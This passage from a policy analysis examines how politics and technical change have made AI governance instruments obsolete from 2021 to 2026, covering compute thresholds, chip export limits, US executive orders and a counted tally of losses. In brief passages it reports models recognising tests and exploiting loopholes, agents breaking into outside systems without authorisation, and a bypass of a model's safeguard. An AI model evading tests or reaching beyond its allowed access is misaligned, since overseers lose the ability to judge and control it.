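Regulators who replace compute thresholds with direct tests of capability will face another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A model can't change how much compute was used to train it, and larger training runs still produce better models. Training compute therefore remains useful as a first filter, though relying on it alone is risky.

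### American limits on chip exports

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that met both a threshold for calculation speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so officials expected slow connections to make Chinese training runs much less efficient.

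Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. By early November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Both were legal to sell. DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800 chips to train the model behind R1, with software that reduced the effect of the slower connections. A gap in the American chip rule therefore helped a company produce a leading model using less compute than the EU's threshold.

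The Commerce Department replaced the test on 17 October 2023, about 11 months after the A800 appeared. It dropped the data-exchange limit and relied on total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to stop companies from getting around the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. The new rule covered the A800 and H800.

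Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 but could move data to and from its memory faster than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than calculating speed for running a finished model. The H20 therefore became more valuable as developers shifted towards computing at the time of use, which also weakened the training thresholds.

Operations per second have since become a poorer measure of hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's new index of chip performance also counts memory and communication between chips.

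The Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, about a year after sales began. In July it said it would grant licences, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Officials had tightened the rule in response to new chips, but the government chose to loosen it.

### How long the repairs took

| Instrument | Technical change | Repair | Time | Result |
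|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | ChatGPT, November 2022 | New chapter, in force August 2024 | 20 months, or 44 to enforcement | Repaired |
| EU AI Act's rules for systems | General-purpose agents, from about 2025 | None specific to agents | Ongoing | In force, with gaps for agent builders |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | o1, September 2024 | None by July 2026 | At least 22 months | In force but weaker |
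| US reporting threshold of 10^26 | Grok-3, February 2025 | None | Not applicable | Already revoked in January 2025 |
| US chip limits of October 2022 | A800, November 2022 | New limits, October 2023 | 11 months | Repaired |
| US chip limits of October 2023 | H20, on sale in 2024 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | About a year | Repaired, then loosened |

New technology ended none of these instruments. The only one that ended was Biden's reporting requirement, which Trump revoked before any known model crossed its threshold. The case for technology as the main cause of obsolescence therefore has to rest on rules that remain in force but cover less of what matters. That can be a serious loss, because companies and voters may assume the rules still work.

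If training compute grows fivefold a year, raising a threshold tenfold keeps it current for 17 months, yet the EU had made no repair 22 months after o1's release. American officials revised their chip limits faster, largely because they can change export rules without a public comment period. Nvidia moved faster still, designing around the first limits within about a month.

### Does law have to lag behind AI?

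Bengio and colleagues do not recommend particular policies, but they describe evidence that emerges slowly and tests that are becoming weaker, which makes it hard to see how detailed rules could keep up. The opposing view is that a technology-neutral law, which regulates uses and effects without naming a technique, does not have to fall behind.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study in which 29 European experts answered anonymous questions over two rounds in 2024. One respondent called the idea that regulation lags behind technology "an old argument and not universally true", citing the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and argued that regulation sets out values with which new technologies have to comply. But in the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments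 over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation.

The history of the AI Act also counts against relying on technology-neutral wording. The 2021 draft was largely neutral because it classified systems by purpose, but general-purpose models still overtook it. Neutral wording helps a law cover new ways of doing a task its drafters had in mind. It helps less when a single product can do almost any task.

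The panel favored enforcement when asked what would keep EU regulation up to date. Eighteen respondents gave resources for the authorities a combined score of 80 out of a possible 90, compared with 71 for powers to update the law and 65 for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on lawmakers' commitment to it than on clever drafting, and cite research on EU telecommunications law that reached a similar conclusion. Only a few respondents came from industry, which may have increased the panel's faith in regulators.

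The large number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold supports the panel's view, because the Commission has had the power to change the threshold since 2024 and has not used it. The panel's answer works less well for models that gain their abilities during use. A larger AI Office could test more of these models, but it would first need a rule for choosing which ones to test.

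## How technical events and politics act on each other

New models made the EU's compute threshold out of date, and disagreement among governments has helped keep it that way. Many cases have both technical and political causes. A technical event can change what politicians want, and politicians decide whether to update a rule when the technology changes. Governments also cite technical progress to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

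### How Mythos changed White House policy

In April 2026, fifteen months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms.

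Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the administration drafted a voluntary scheme instead. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony, then signed a softer version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409.

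Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal networks and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The provisions on AI models had a 60-day deadline. The National Security Agency (NSA) would lead classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

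Freshfields' *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes section 3(c) of the order as an explicit ban on mandatory licensing. The wording in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is narrower, stating that "nothing in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section to require licences, but they keep any power to do so under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before foreign nationals could use two Anthropic models.

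| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety, civil rights, privacy, workers, competition and government use | Cybersecurity and national security |
| Models covered | Training compute above 10^26 operations, as an interim test | Hacking ability above a classified level |
| Developers' duties | Report training, security measures and red-team results | None |
| Who judges the models | Developers test, government receives the results | Government tests models that developers offer |
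| Source of the information | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Companies' consent |

People disagree about how much of a reversal the order was. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead presents the order as part of the same programme that eliminated Biden's policies. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, rejects the claims that the order was a reversal and that Trump borrowed from Biden, and treats the licensing clause as the most important part.

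The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the new order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's, but describes a continuing shift from AI safety to security. The new order may have changed little for developers. CSIS notes that five leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models. Mythos seems to have led the White House to accept that the government needed a settled role in testing, but not that companies should have new duties.

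Trump's order avoids one weakness of Biden's, because a test of hacking ability should catch a capable model trained with little compute. The NSA can also adjust the level without a new order. But outsiders cannot check the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

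### The September accord and the October task force

In another incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached outside systems from test environments without authorisation, and Meta also disclosed an incident. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted time for safety measures to catch up.

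On 29 September Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models are to monitor them for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the clause on models that hack other systems to recent disclosures by three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

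Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the signatories did not settle who chooses the auditors or which standards apply. They left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

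On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton's stated priority was still speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The group's reported charter also includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The members have 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If they recommend such a requirement and Trump accepts it, his administration will have brought back compulsory reporting, though for incidents rather than training runs.

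Technical events thus pushed an administration that opposes regulation towards more oversight in three steps over four months. None of the steps has a firm legal basis, and a later president could revoke the order, ignore the accord and dissolve the task force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

### Burnham and the "Manchester Compact"

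The comparison is cleaner in Britain because one person held office before and after the events. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. When members of Parliament asked him in the autumn about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from the British institute, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

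In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham also received a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The staff were also tracking how long a hacking task AI could complete alone. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that length had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five. An eight-month doubling time means growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with about 5.3 times for five months.

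On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the wrong hands. The institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

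Burnham's position hardened between July and November, and no election or change of minister explains the shift. The attack and the letter are the obvious possible causes, but investigators had not finished their work, and Burnham said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI had enabled it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Politico journalist's view that his office felt it had to show it was in control of the issue, so public alarm probably mattered alongside the technical evidence.

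The compact is still only a proposal, with no text or signatories. Even so, it is a marked change from the Paris and New Delhi summits, which moved away from safety under leaders who had been in power since before Bletchley. A sitting government can also move back towards safety when the technology frightens its leaders.

### Policy drift: when nobody updates the rule

Technology can also overtake a rule because politicians do not update the rule. The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of policy drift in a 2004 study of American social programmes. A policy drifts when its effects change because circumstances have changed and nobody has adapted its text. A common example is the US federal minimum wage, which stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the mid-2020s while inflation reduced what it could buy.

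Hacker argued that drift can be deliberate. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme may be able to block its updates, which is easier and attracts less attention. Drift therefore requires a widening gap between a rule and the conditions it governs, and somebody who could close the gap but doesn't. Pure overtaking, as when Nvidia designed a chip to stay under an American limit, requires only the gap.

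The Commission has had the power to update the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations since 2024 but had not done so by July 2026. Any new figure would decide whether Mistral's models stay above the threshold, so proposing one would start an argument. The Commission was also steering the Digital Omnibus through Parliament for much of that time and may not have wanted a second dispute about the same law, although that is a guess from the timing.

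This drift differs from Hacker's cases in that the outdated threshold covers more models than a small staff can oversee well, whereas an outdated minimum wage protects workers less.

Cuts to staff and budgets can weaken a rule in the same way. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren notes that the federal government has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially, and suggests that the Treasury got a leading role in the 2026 order partly because it is one of the few agencies with capacity left. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen warns that evaluators who cannot keep up with AI will test "yesterday's models against yesterday's threats".

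The staff an agency needs depends partly on how many models it reviews at once. On average, that number equals the models arriving each month multiplied by the months each review takes. In one recent period, companies released six models in three months, or two a month. If all six had qualified, evaluators would have had about six models under review at a time with 90-day reviews, or about two with 30-day reviews. An agency that loses staff can shorten its reviews or raise the level at which a model qualifies. Either choice would weaken the scheme without any change to the order, and because the level is classified, the public might never find out.

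### Checking a stated reason

Officials sometimes give a technical reason for a decision they wanted to make anyway. For example, they cited technical progress when they adopted new names for the international network of institutes and for AI itself, but that progress did not explain the new names.

The timing of events and the text of drafts can help explain a political decision. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reconstruct the day Trump cancelled the signing of his order. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But the leaked draft was voluntary and already contained the clause on licensing. That morning David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned to warn that a voluntary review could harden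 into a licensing regime and slow American companies. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation".

According to CSIS, the signed version differs from the leaked draft mainly in cutting the government's early access from 90 days to 30. A shorter delay answers a worry about speed, so Trump's stated reason has some support, but the phone call better explains why the objection succeeded on that particular morning.

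The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is harder to judge. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from helping users find software flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

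A political motive is also plausible. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the NSA's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. The letter came ten days after the order, although under a different power.

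The scope of the letter does not settle the question. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is a weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5 than to restrict Fable 5, and an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. But export controls apply only to foreign access, so officials may just have used the power they had. How the controls ended fits a technical concern somewhat better. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them at the end of June after a review with the company, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The best evidence would be that evaluation and the date officials learned of the bypass.

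### A rule for assigning causes

The immediate cause of a loss is the last event that made it happen when it did, and the underlying cause is whatever made such an event likely. Sacks's call was the immediate cause of the ceremony's cancellation, and a long-running dispute inside the administration over regulation was the underlying one. Counting only immediate causes will bias the results towards politics, because a legal instrument usually ends with somebody's signature, whatever led to it.

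A fairer rule is to ask two questions about each case. Would the instrument have lost relevance at about the same time (within a year, for example) without the election or other political change? Would it have done so without the technical event? If only the political change was necessary, the cause is politics. If only the technical event was necessary, the cause is technology. If both were necessary, the case belongs to both. If the instrument would have lost relevance without either, the analyst should look for another cause, such as an agency that was never ready.

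| Loss | Without the political change | Without the technical event | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, revoked January 2025 | Probably still in force | Still revoked | Politics |
| Canada's AI bill, lapsed January 2025 | Probably still before Parliament | Might have passed earlier | Politics, possibly both |
| US chip limits of 2022, overtaken by the A800 | Still overtaken | Still effective | Technology |
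| EU threshold, too many models covered | Probably raised | Still selective | Both |
| EU threshold, reasoning models missed | Still missed | Still a fair guide to ability | Technology |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed July 2026 | In force, but poorly enforced | Still postponed | Politics |
| Public reports by the US testing centre, halted June 2026 | Probably continued | Probably continued | Both |

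The immediate cause of the halt in the last row was political, but a technical event probably contributed. Officials stopped the centre's reports while agencies carried out the June order, which Trump would probably not have signed that month if Mythos had not appeared. The order would not have led to a halt without rival factions in the administration competing for control of testing.

The EU's high-risk duties do not fit the rule neatly. Late standards and missing authorities would have weakened the duties anyway, but only a political decision could postpone their legal date and exempt products sold in the meantime. The EU threshold appears twice because it has failed in two ways, and raising it would fix only the first.

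Percentages are misleading when some losses have both causes. Suppose that six of ten losses needed a political change and six needed a technical event, with two needing both. Politics and technology would each account for 60% of the losses, for a total of 120%. To make the shares add up to 100%, an analyst must decide how to divide the two shared losses, and that choice could determine which cause appears to lead.

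One objection is that technology lies behind all of it, since Biden might never have signed an AI order without ChatGPT. The rule avoids this problem by counting only technical events that came after the instrument was made. It works less well for gradual change. If AI slowly becomes frightening enough to decide an election, the analyst has no single event to remove and must guess how people would have voted if models had been weaker.

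The answers are also only as reliable as the evidence about what people would have done. That evidence is strong for Biden's order, because the Republican platform had promised the revocation six months before it happened. It is weak for Canada, because nobody can know how quickly the committee would have finished without the amendments on general-purpose AI. A count should therefore mark the uncertain cases and show how the result changes when they are classified differently.

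## Counting the cases from 2023 to 2026

The cause in a single case can be settled by asking whether the instrument would have lost relevance without the political change, and whether it would have done so without the technical event. A count requires asking both questions about many instruments, including those that still work. Several organisations keep lists that could supply the cases, but none of the lists described below records why an instrument ended. The count in this section is therefore this reference's own, and it is small.

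### What existing databases record

AGORA is an archive of about 1,000 AI laws, regulations and policies, run by a research group at Georgetown University. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, its staff label each document "Proposed", "Enacted" or "Defunct" and date the label, but do not record the cause of a change in status. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort the archive and found that 43% of its binding documents were enacted and 46% defunct.

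The 46% probably measures how many bills never pass, so it isn't a failure rate for governance instruments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the archive consists mainly of proposals from the United States, most of them federal. Bills that have not passed die when each two-year Congress ends. A bill that never got a hearing carries the same label as a revoked executive order. The Emerging Technology Observatory also warns against drawing broad conclusions about China or Britain from the few documents it holds.

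The OECD's policy navigator covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and national officials and OECD experts fill it in. Each entry has a status, a start year and an end year. Whole years are too coarse for instruments that last 15 months or less, and the status can hide the loss of part of a body's work. In *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, OECD analysts list the British body as active since 2023, although it dropped its work on bias. Entries can also contain errors. The OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026) says that order revoked Biden's order and "all actions taken under it", but an order signed three days earlier revoked Biden's order and left agencies' earlier work in place.

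Some instruments expire as planned. The economics consultancy Oxera (2026), which maps AI policies using OECD data, removed six policies from Austria, Croatia, Sweden and Britain that ran out in 2025. Their expiry need not have had anything to do with politics or technology.

Academic datasets were built for other questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 instruments and finds that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. It is a single snapshot, taken on 30 July 2026, and leaves out the United States and China. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) assigns causes to 57 governance failures from several fields. It attributes 11 to "governance lag", meaning that institutions update more slowly than the hazard changes. None of its seven categories is a change of government,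 so it files the revocation of Biden's order under "enforcement gap".

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) applies a trained classifier to pairs of Chinese policy directives on AI from 1980 to 2024 and finds 18 outright reversals, all under Xi Jinping. A new leader cannot have caused them, and China has no competitive national elections, so a count that looked only for elections would miss them. The classifier also found 1,233 other changes of direction under Xi and only 46 under Hu Jintao. At the same ratio of reversals to other changes, Hu's period would have contained fewer than one reversal, so the 18 reversals do not show that Xi reverses policy unusually often.

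The best model for this count comes from a neighbouring field. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) tracks 409 instruments on misinformation and disinformation. Of these, 282 still operate and 34 have been repealed, withdrawn, replaced or struck down, which is 11% of the 316 known to have operated. Sixteen of the 34 were temporary COVID-19 measures, and without them the share falls to 18 of 300, or 6%. Even this dataset is inconsistent about drafts, counting 34 as lapsed or never enacted in one place and 34 as still under consideration in another, which suggests that some pending bills were counted as dead. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* makes no claims about what caused instruments to end.

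### The sampling rule

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) argues that anyone comparing national policies must state a unit of analysis, to avoid picking only the convenient documents, and a cut-off date, to avoid combining instruments that were never in force together.

The sample covers national and international AI instruments that governments or intergovernmental bodies have adopted or formally proposed since January 2021, with a cut-off of 5 December 2026. It includes instruments from the United States (federal government only), the EU, Britain, Canada, China, South Korea, Japan and multinational bodies. It excludes bills introduced by individual legislators. It also excludes company pledges, as Schwab and colleagues do.

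Each document or body with its own legal status counts as one instrument, with two exceptions. The EU's AI Act counts as three because its bans, its high-risk duties and its rules for general-purpose models have had different outcomes. The White House budget office's paired memoranda on using and buying AI count as one because officials replaced them together. An amendment does not count as a new instrument. If an instrument has had several losses, the table gives the most serious, or the earliest if they are equally serious.

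A complete loss means the instrument has ended or the draft has failed. In a partial loss the instrument still exists, but a government has redirected or postponed it, or technology has overtaken part of it. Durations are in whole months, from adoption or proposal to the end or the cut-off.

| Instrument | Form | Start | Months | Present status | Form of loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
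| US: Biden's AI order | Executive order | Oct 2023 | 15 | Ended Jan 2025 | Revocation | Politics |
| US: 2024 memoranda on agencies' AI | Guidance | Mar 2024 | 13 | Ended Apr 2025 | Revocation | Politics |
| US: quarterly reports on training runs | Draft regulation | Sep 2024 | 4 | Unfinished in Jan 2025 | Lapse | Politics |
| US: worldwide chip-export rule | Regulation | Jan 2025 | 4 | Dropped May 2025 | Revocation | Politics |
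| US: chip limits for China | Regulation | Oct 2022 | 50 | In force, amended | Overtaking | Technology |
| US: AI testing centre | Institute | Nov 2023 | 37 | Working, few public findings | Redirection | Both |
| US: NIST's risk framework | Voluntary framework | Jan 2023 | 47 | In use | None | |
| US: Trump's replacement AI order | Executive order | Jan 2025 | 23 | In force | None | |
| US: 2025 memoranda on agencies' AI | Guidance | Apr 2025 | 20 | In force | None | |
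| US: Trump's order on testing models | Executive order | Jun 2026 | 6 | In force | None | |
| EU: first draft of the AI Act | Draft law | Apr 2021 | 38 | Became law in 2024 | Overtaking | Technology |
| EU: AI Act, banned practices | Law | Jun 2024 | 30 | In force | None | |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Law | Jun 2024 | 30 | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Postponement | Politics |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Jun 2024 | 30 | In force | Overtaking | Technology |
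| EU: AI Liability Directive | Draft law | Sep 2022 | 37 | Withdrawn Oct 2025 | Lapse | Politics |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Institute | Nov 2023 | 37 | Working | Redirection | Politics |
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Draft law | Jun 2022 | 31 | Died Jan 2025 | Lapse | Politics, possibly both |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Institute | Nov 2024 | 25 | Working | None | |
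| China: measures on generative AI | Regulation | Jul 2023 | 41 | In force | None | |
| China: measures on humanlike AI | Regulation | Apr 2026 | 8 | In force | None | |
| South Korea: AI Framework Act | Law | Jan 2025 | 23 | In force | None | |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Law | May 2025 | 19 | In force | None | |
| Summits that began at Bletchley | Declarations | Nov 2023 | 37 | Continue with other priorities | Redirection | Politics |
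| Network of AI institutes | International body | Nov 2024 | 25 | Working | Redirection | Politics |
| Council of Europe's AI treaty | Treaty | May 2024 | 31 | Not in force by mid-June 2026 | None | |

The Chinese measures on humanlike AI are the newest law in the table. Five agencies issued them in April 2026 to govern services that offer sustained emotional interaction through a simulated personality, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026). They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors.

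The sample covers only prominent instruments and is far from complete. Patel (2026), in *AI Governance in 2025*, lists more than 70 milestones for that year alone. Because cancellations make news, a sample of prominent instruments probably contains too many losses. Countries outside the named set could also have added losses. For example, Schwab and colleagues report that South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

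### Totals and rates

Fourteen of the 25 instruments have lost at least some relevance. Politics caused ten of those losses, technology three, and both together one. A change of government or leader caused six of the ten: the four American cancellations, Canada's bill and the new name of the international network. The other four came from governments that stayed in office, or from summits that moved to a new host.

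A total ignores how long each instrument was exposed to risk, which is why the rates use instrument-years. The American instruments existed for 219 months between them, the European ones for 165, Britain's for 37, Canada's for 56, China's for 49, South Korea's for 23, Japan's for 19 and the international ones for 93:

219 + 165 + 37 + 56 + 49 + 23 + 19 + 93 = 661 months

661 ÷ 12 = 55.1 instrument-years

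Ten political losses over 55.1 instrument-years is a rate of about 18 per 100 instrument-years. The other rates use the same calculation.

| Cause | All losses | Per 100 instrument-years | Complete losses | Per 100 instrument-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 18.2 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Technology | 3 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 (upper limit 5.4) |
| Both | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 (upper limit 5.4) |
| Total | 14 | 25.4 | 6 | 10.9 |

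Technology ended no instrument in the sample, but the true rate of such losses could still be above zero. If technology ended instruments at a constant rate of r per instrument-year, the chance of seeing no such loss in 55.1 instrument-years would be e^(−55.1r). That chance falls to 5% when 55.1r equals ln 20, or about 3. The approximate 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 3 ÷ 55.1 = 0.054, or 5.4 complete losses per 100 instrument-years, which is half the observed political rate.

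The zero for technology also depends on classifying changes by their legal form. In October 2023 American officials replaced the main test in their chip limits because Nvidia had designed around it. That counts here as an amendment, while the replacement of the 2024 memoranda counts as a revocation, because those are the legal forms officials used. If changes were classified by substance, the first chip limits could count as a complete loss. Technology would then account for one loss (1.8 per 100 instrument-years) and politics for six.

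Ten of the 25 instruments and four of the six complete losses are from the United States. The other two losses were drafts, in Canada and the EU, so no adopted instrument in the table from outside the United States has ended completely. South Korea elected a new president in June 2025 and Japan changed prime ministers that October, but both countries' AI laws remain in force.

### Recounts under other rules

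Many of these classifications are open to dispute, so the next table shows the counts with one rule changed at a time. In the first recount, the British institute and the international network no longer count as losses, but the American centre still does, because it lost its public reports as well as its name. Excluding drafts removes four instruments and 110 months, which leaves 551 months, or 45.9 instrument-years. The mixed cases are the American centre and Canada's bill, which amendments prompted by ChatGPT may have fatally delayed.

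| Rule | Politics | Technology | Both | Political losses per 100 instrument-years | Technological losses per 100 instrument-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 10 | 3 | 1 | 18.2 | 5.4 |
| Renamings excluded | 8 | 3 | 1 | 14.5 | 5.4 |
| Postponement excluded | 9 | 3 | 1 | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| Drafts excluded | 7 | 2 | 1 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Mixed cases moved to politics | 11 | 3 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
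| Mixed cases moved to technology | 9 | 5 | 0 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| 2024 US election counted once | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| All three exclusions, and the election counted once | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Political turnover accounts for more cases than technical change when any one of the counting rules is changed. The lead disappears only when all the rules that work against politics apply at once. That leaves two political events, the US election and the change in the summits' priorities, and two technical cases, the chip limits and the EU's compute threshold.

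Five of the ten political losses go back to Trump's victory in November 2024: the four American cancellations and, less certainly, the network's new name. Counting them as one event is the most important adjustment to the tally. If American pressure also explains the British renaming and the EU's delay, those belong to the same event, which leaves four political events against three technical ones.

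Counting the election once also weakens the statistical evidence on complete losses. If politics and technology were equally likely to end an instrument, the chance that politics caused all six complete losses would be 1 in 64. But four of the six are hardly independent, because the same administration caused them within four months. Treating those four as one event leaves three events, and the chance that politics caused all three would be 1 in 8.

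The comparison also depends on whether drafts are counted. Without them, political turnover caused three complete losses in 45.9 instrument-years, or 6.5 per 100 instrument-years. Technical change caused none, but the upper limit on its rate is 3 ÷ 45.9, which is also 6.5 per 100. The data therefore cannot rule out that technical change ends finished instruments as often as political turnover does.

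Adding 20 little-noticed regulations that still work to the sample would lower both rates, but political turnover would still account for ten losses and technical change for three. The ratio between the rates stays the same however many survivors are added, because both rates share a denominator. Only a loss missing from the table could change it.

### Losses that the count can miss

Any losses missing from this count are probably technological, because no dated document records when technology overtakes an instrument. Eleven instruments in the table have no recorded loss, and technology would need seven more losses to equal politics. Seven is a lot to have missed among 11, but nobody has checked each instrument against current AI systems, and some, such as China's 2023 measures on generative AI, predate the spread of AI agents.

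The instruments have also existed for an average of only 2.2 years, and 18 of the 25 still exist in some form. The sample covers one change of party in the White House and about four years of rapid AI progress since ChatGPT, so a single unusual election or breakthrough can dominate it.

Assigning causes takes judgment, and another analyst might assign them differently. Le and colleagues compared their own labels with the findings of official inquiries into eight failures, and the two matched in four. Their categories are finer than politics and technology, so agreement should be easier here. Even so, the six recounts, which each change a single rule, are a better guide than the main count alone.

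The count also cannot show whether technical change would have made an instrument obsolete if it had not been abolished first. Trump revoked Biden's order a few weeks before the first known model crossed its compute threshold. If he had kept it, officials might have updated the threshold every year, or they might have left it alone, as the European Commission has done with its own. The count records the order as a political loss in either case.

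Counting instrument-years corrects for part of this, because an abolished instrument stops adding to the denominator. The correction works only if the risk of being overtaken by technical change is about the same at every age. For a threshold set above the largest existing models, the risk is close to zero at first and rises as developers approach it. If such an instrument is abolished early, it contributes only its lowest-risk years, so the resulting rate understates the risk from technical change.

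The problem is greatest for rules that depend on a published number, as six instruments in the table do. Political turnover ended Biden's order after 15 months, and the draft reporting rule and the worldwide chip-export rule after four months each. Technical change overtook the chip limits for China and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The duties in the sixth instrument, South Korea's act, began only in January 2026.

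| Instruments | Instrument-years | Overtaken | Per 100 instrument-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a published technical number | 10.5 | 2 | 19.0 |
| Without one | 44.6 | 1 | 2.2 |

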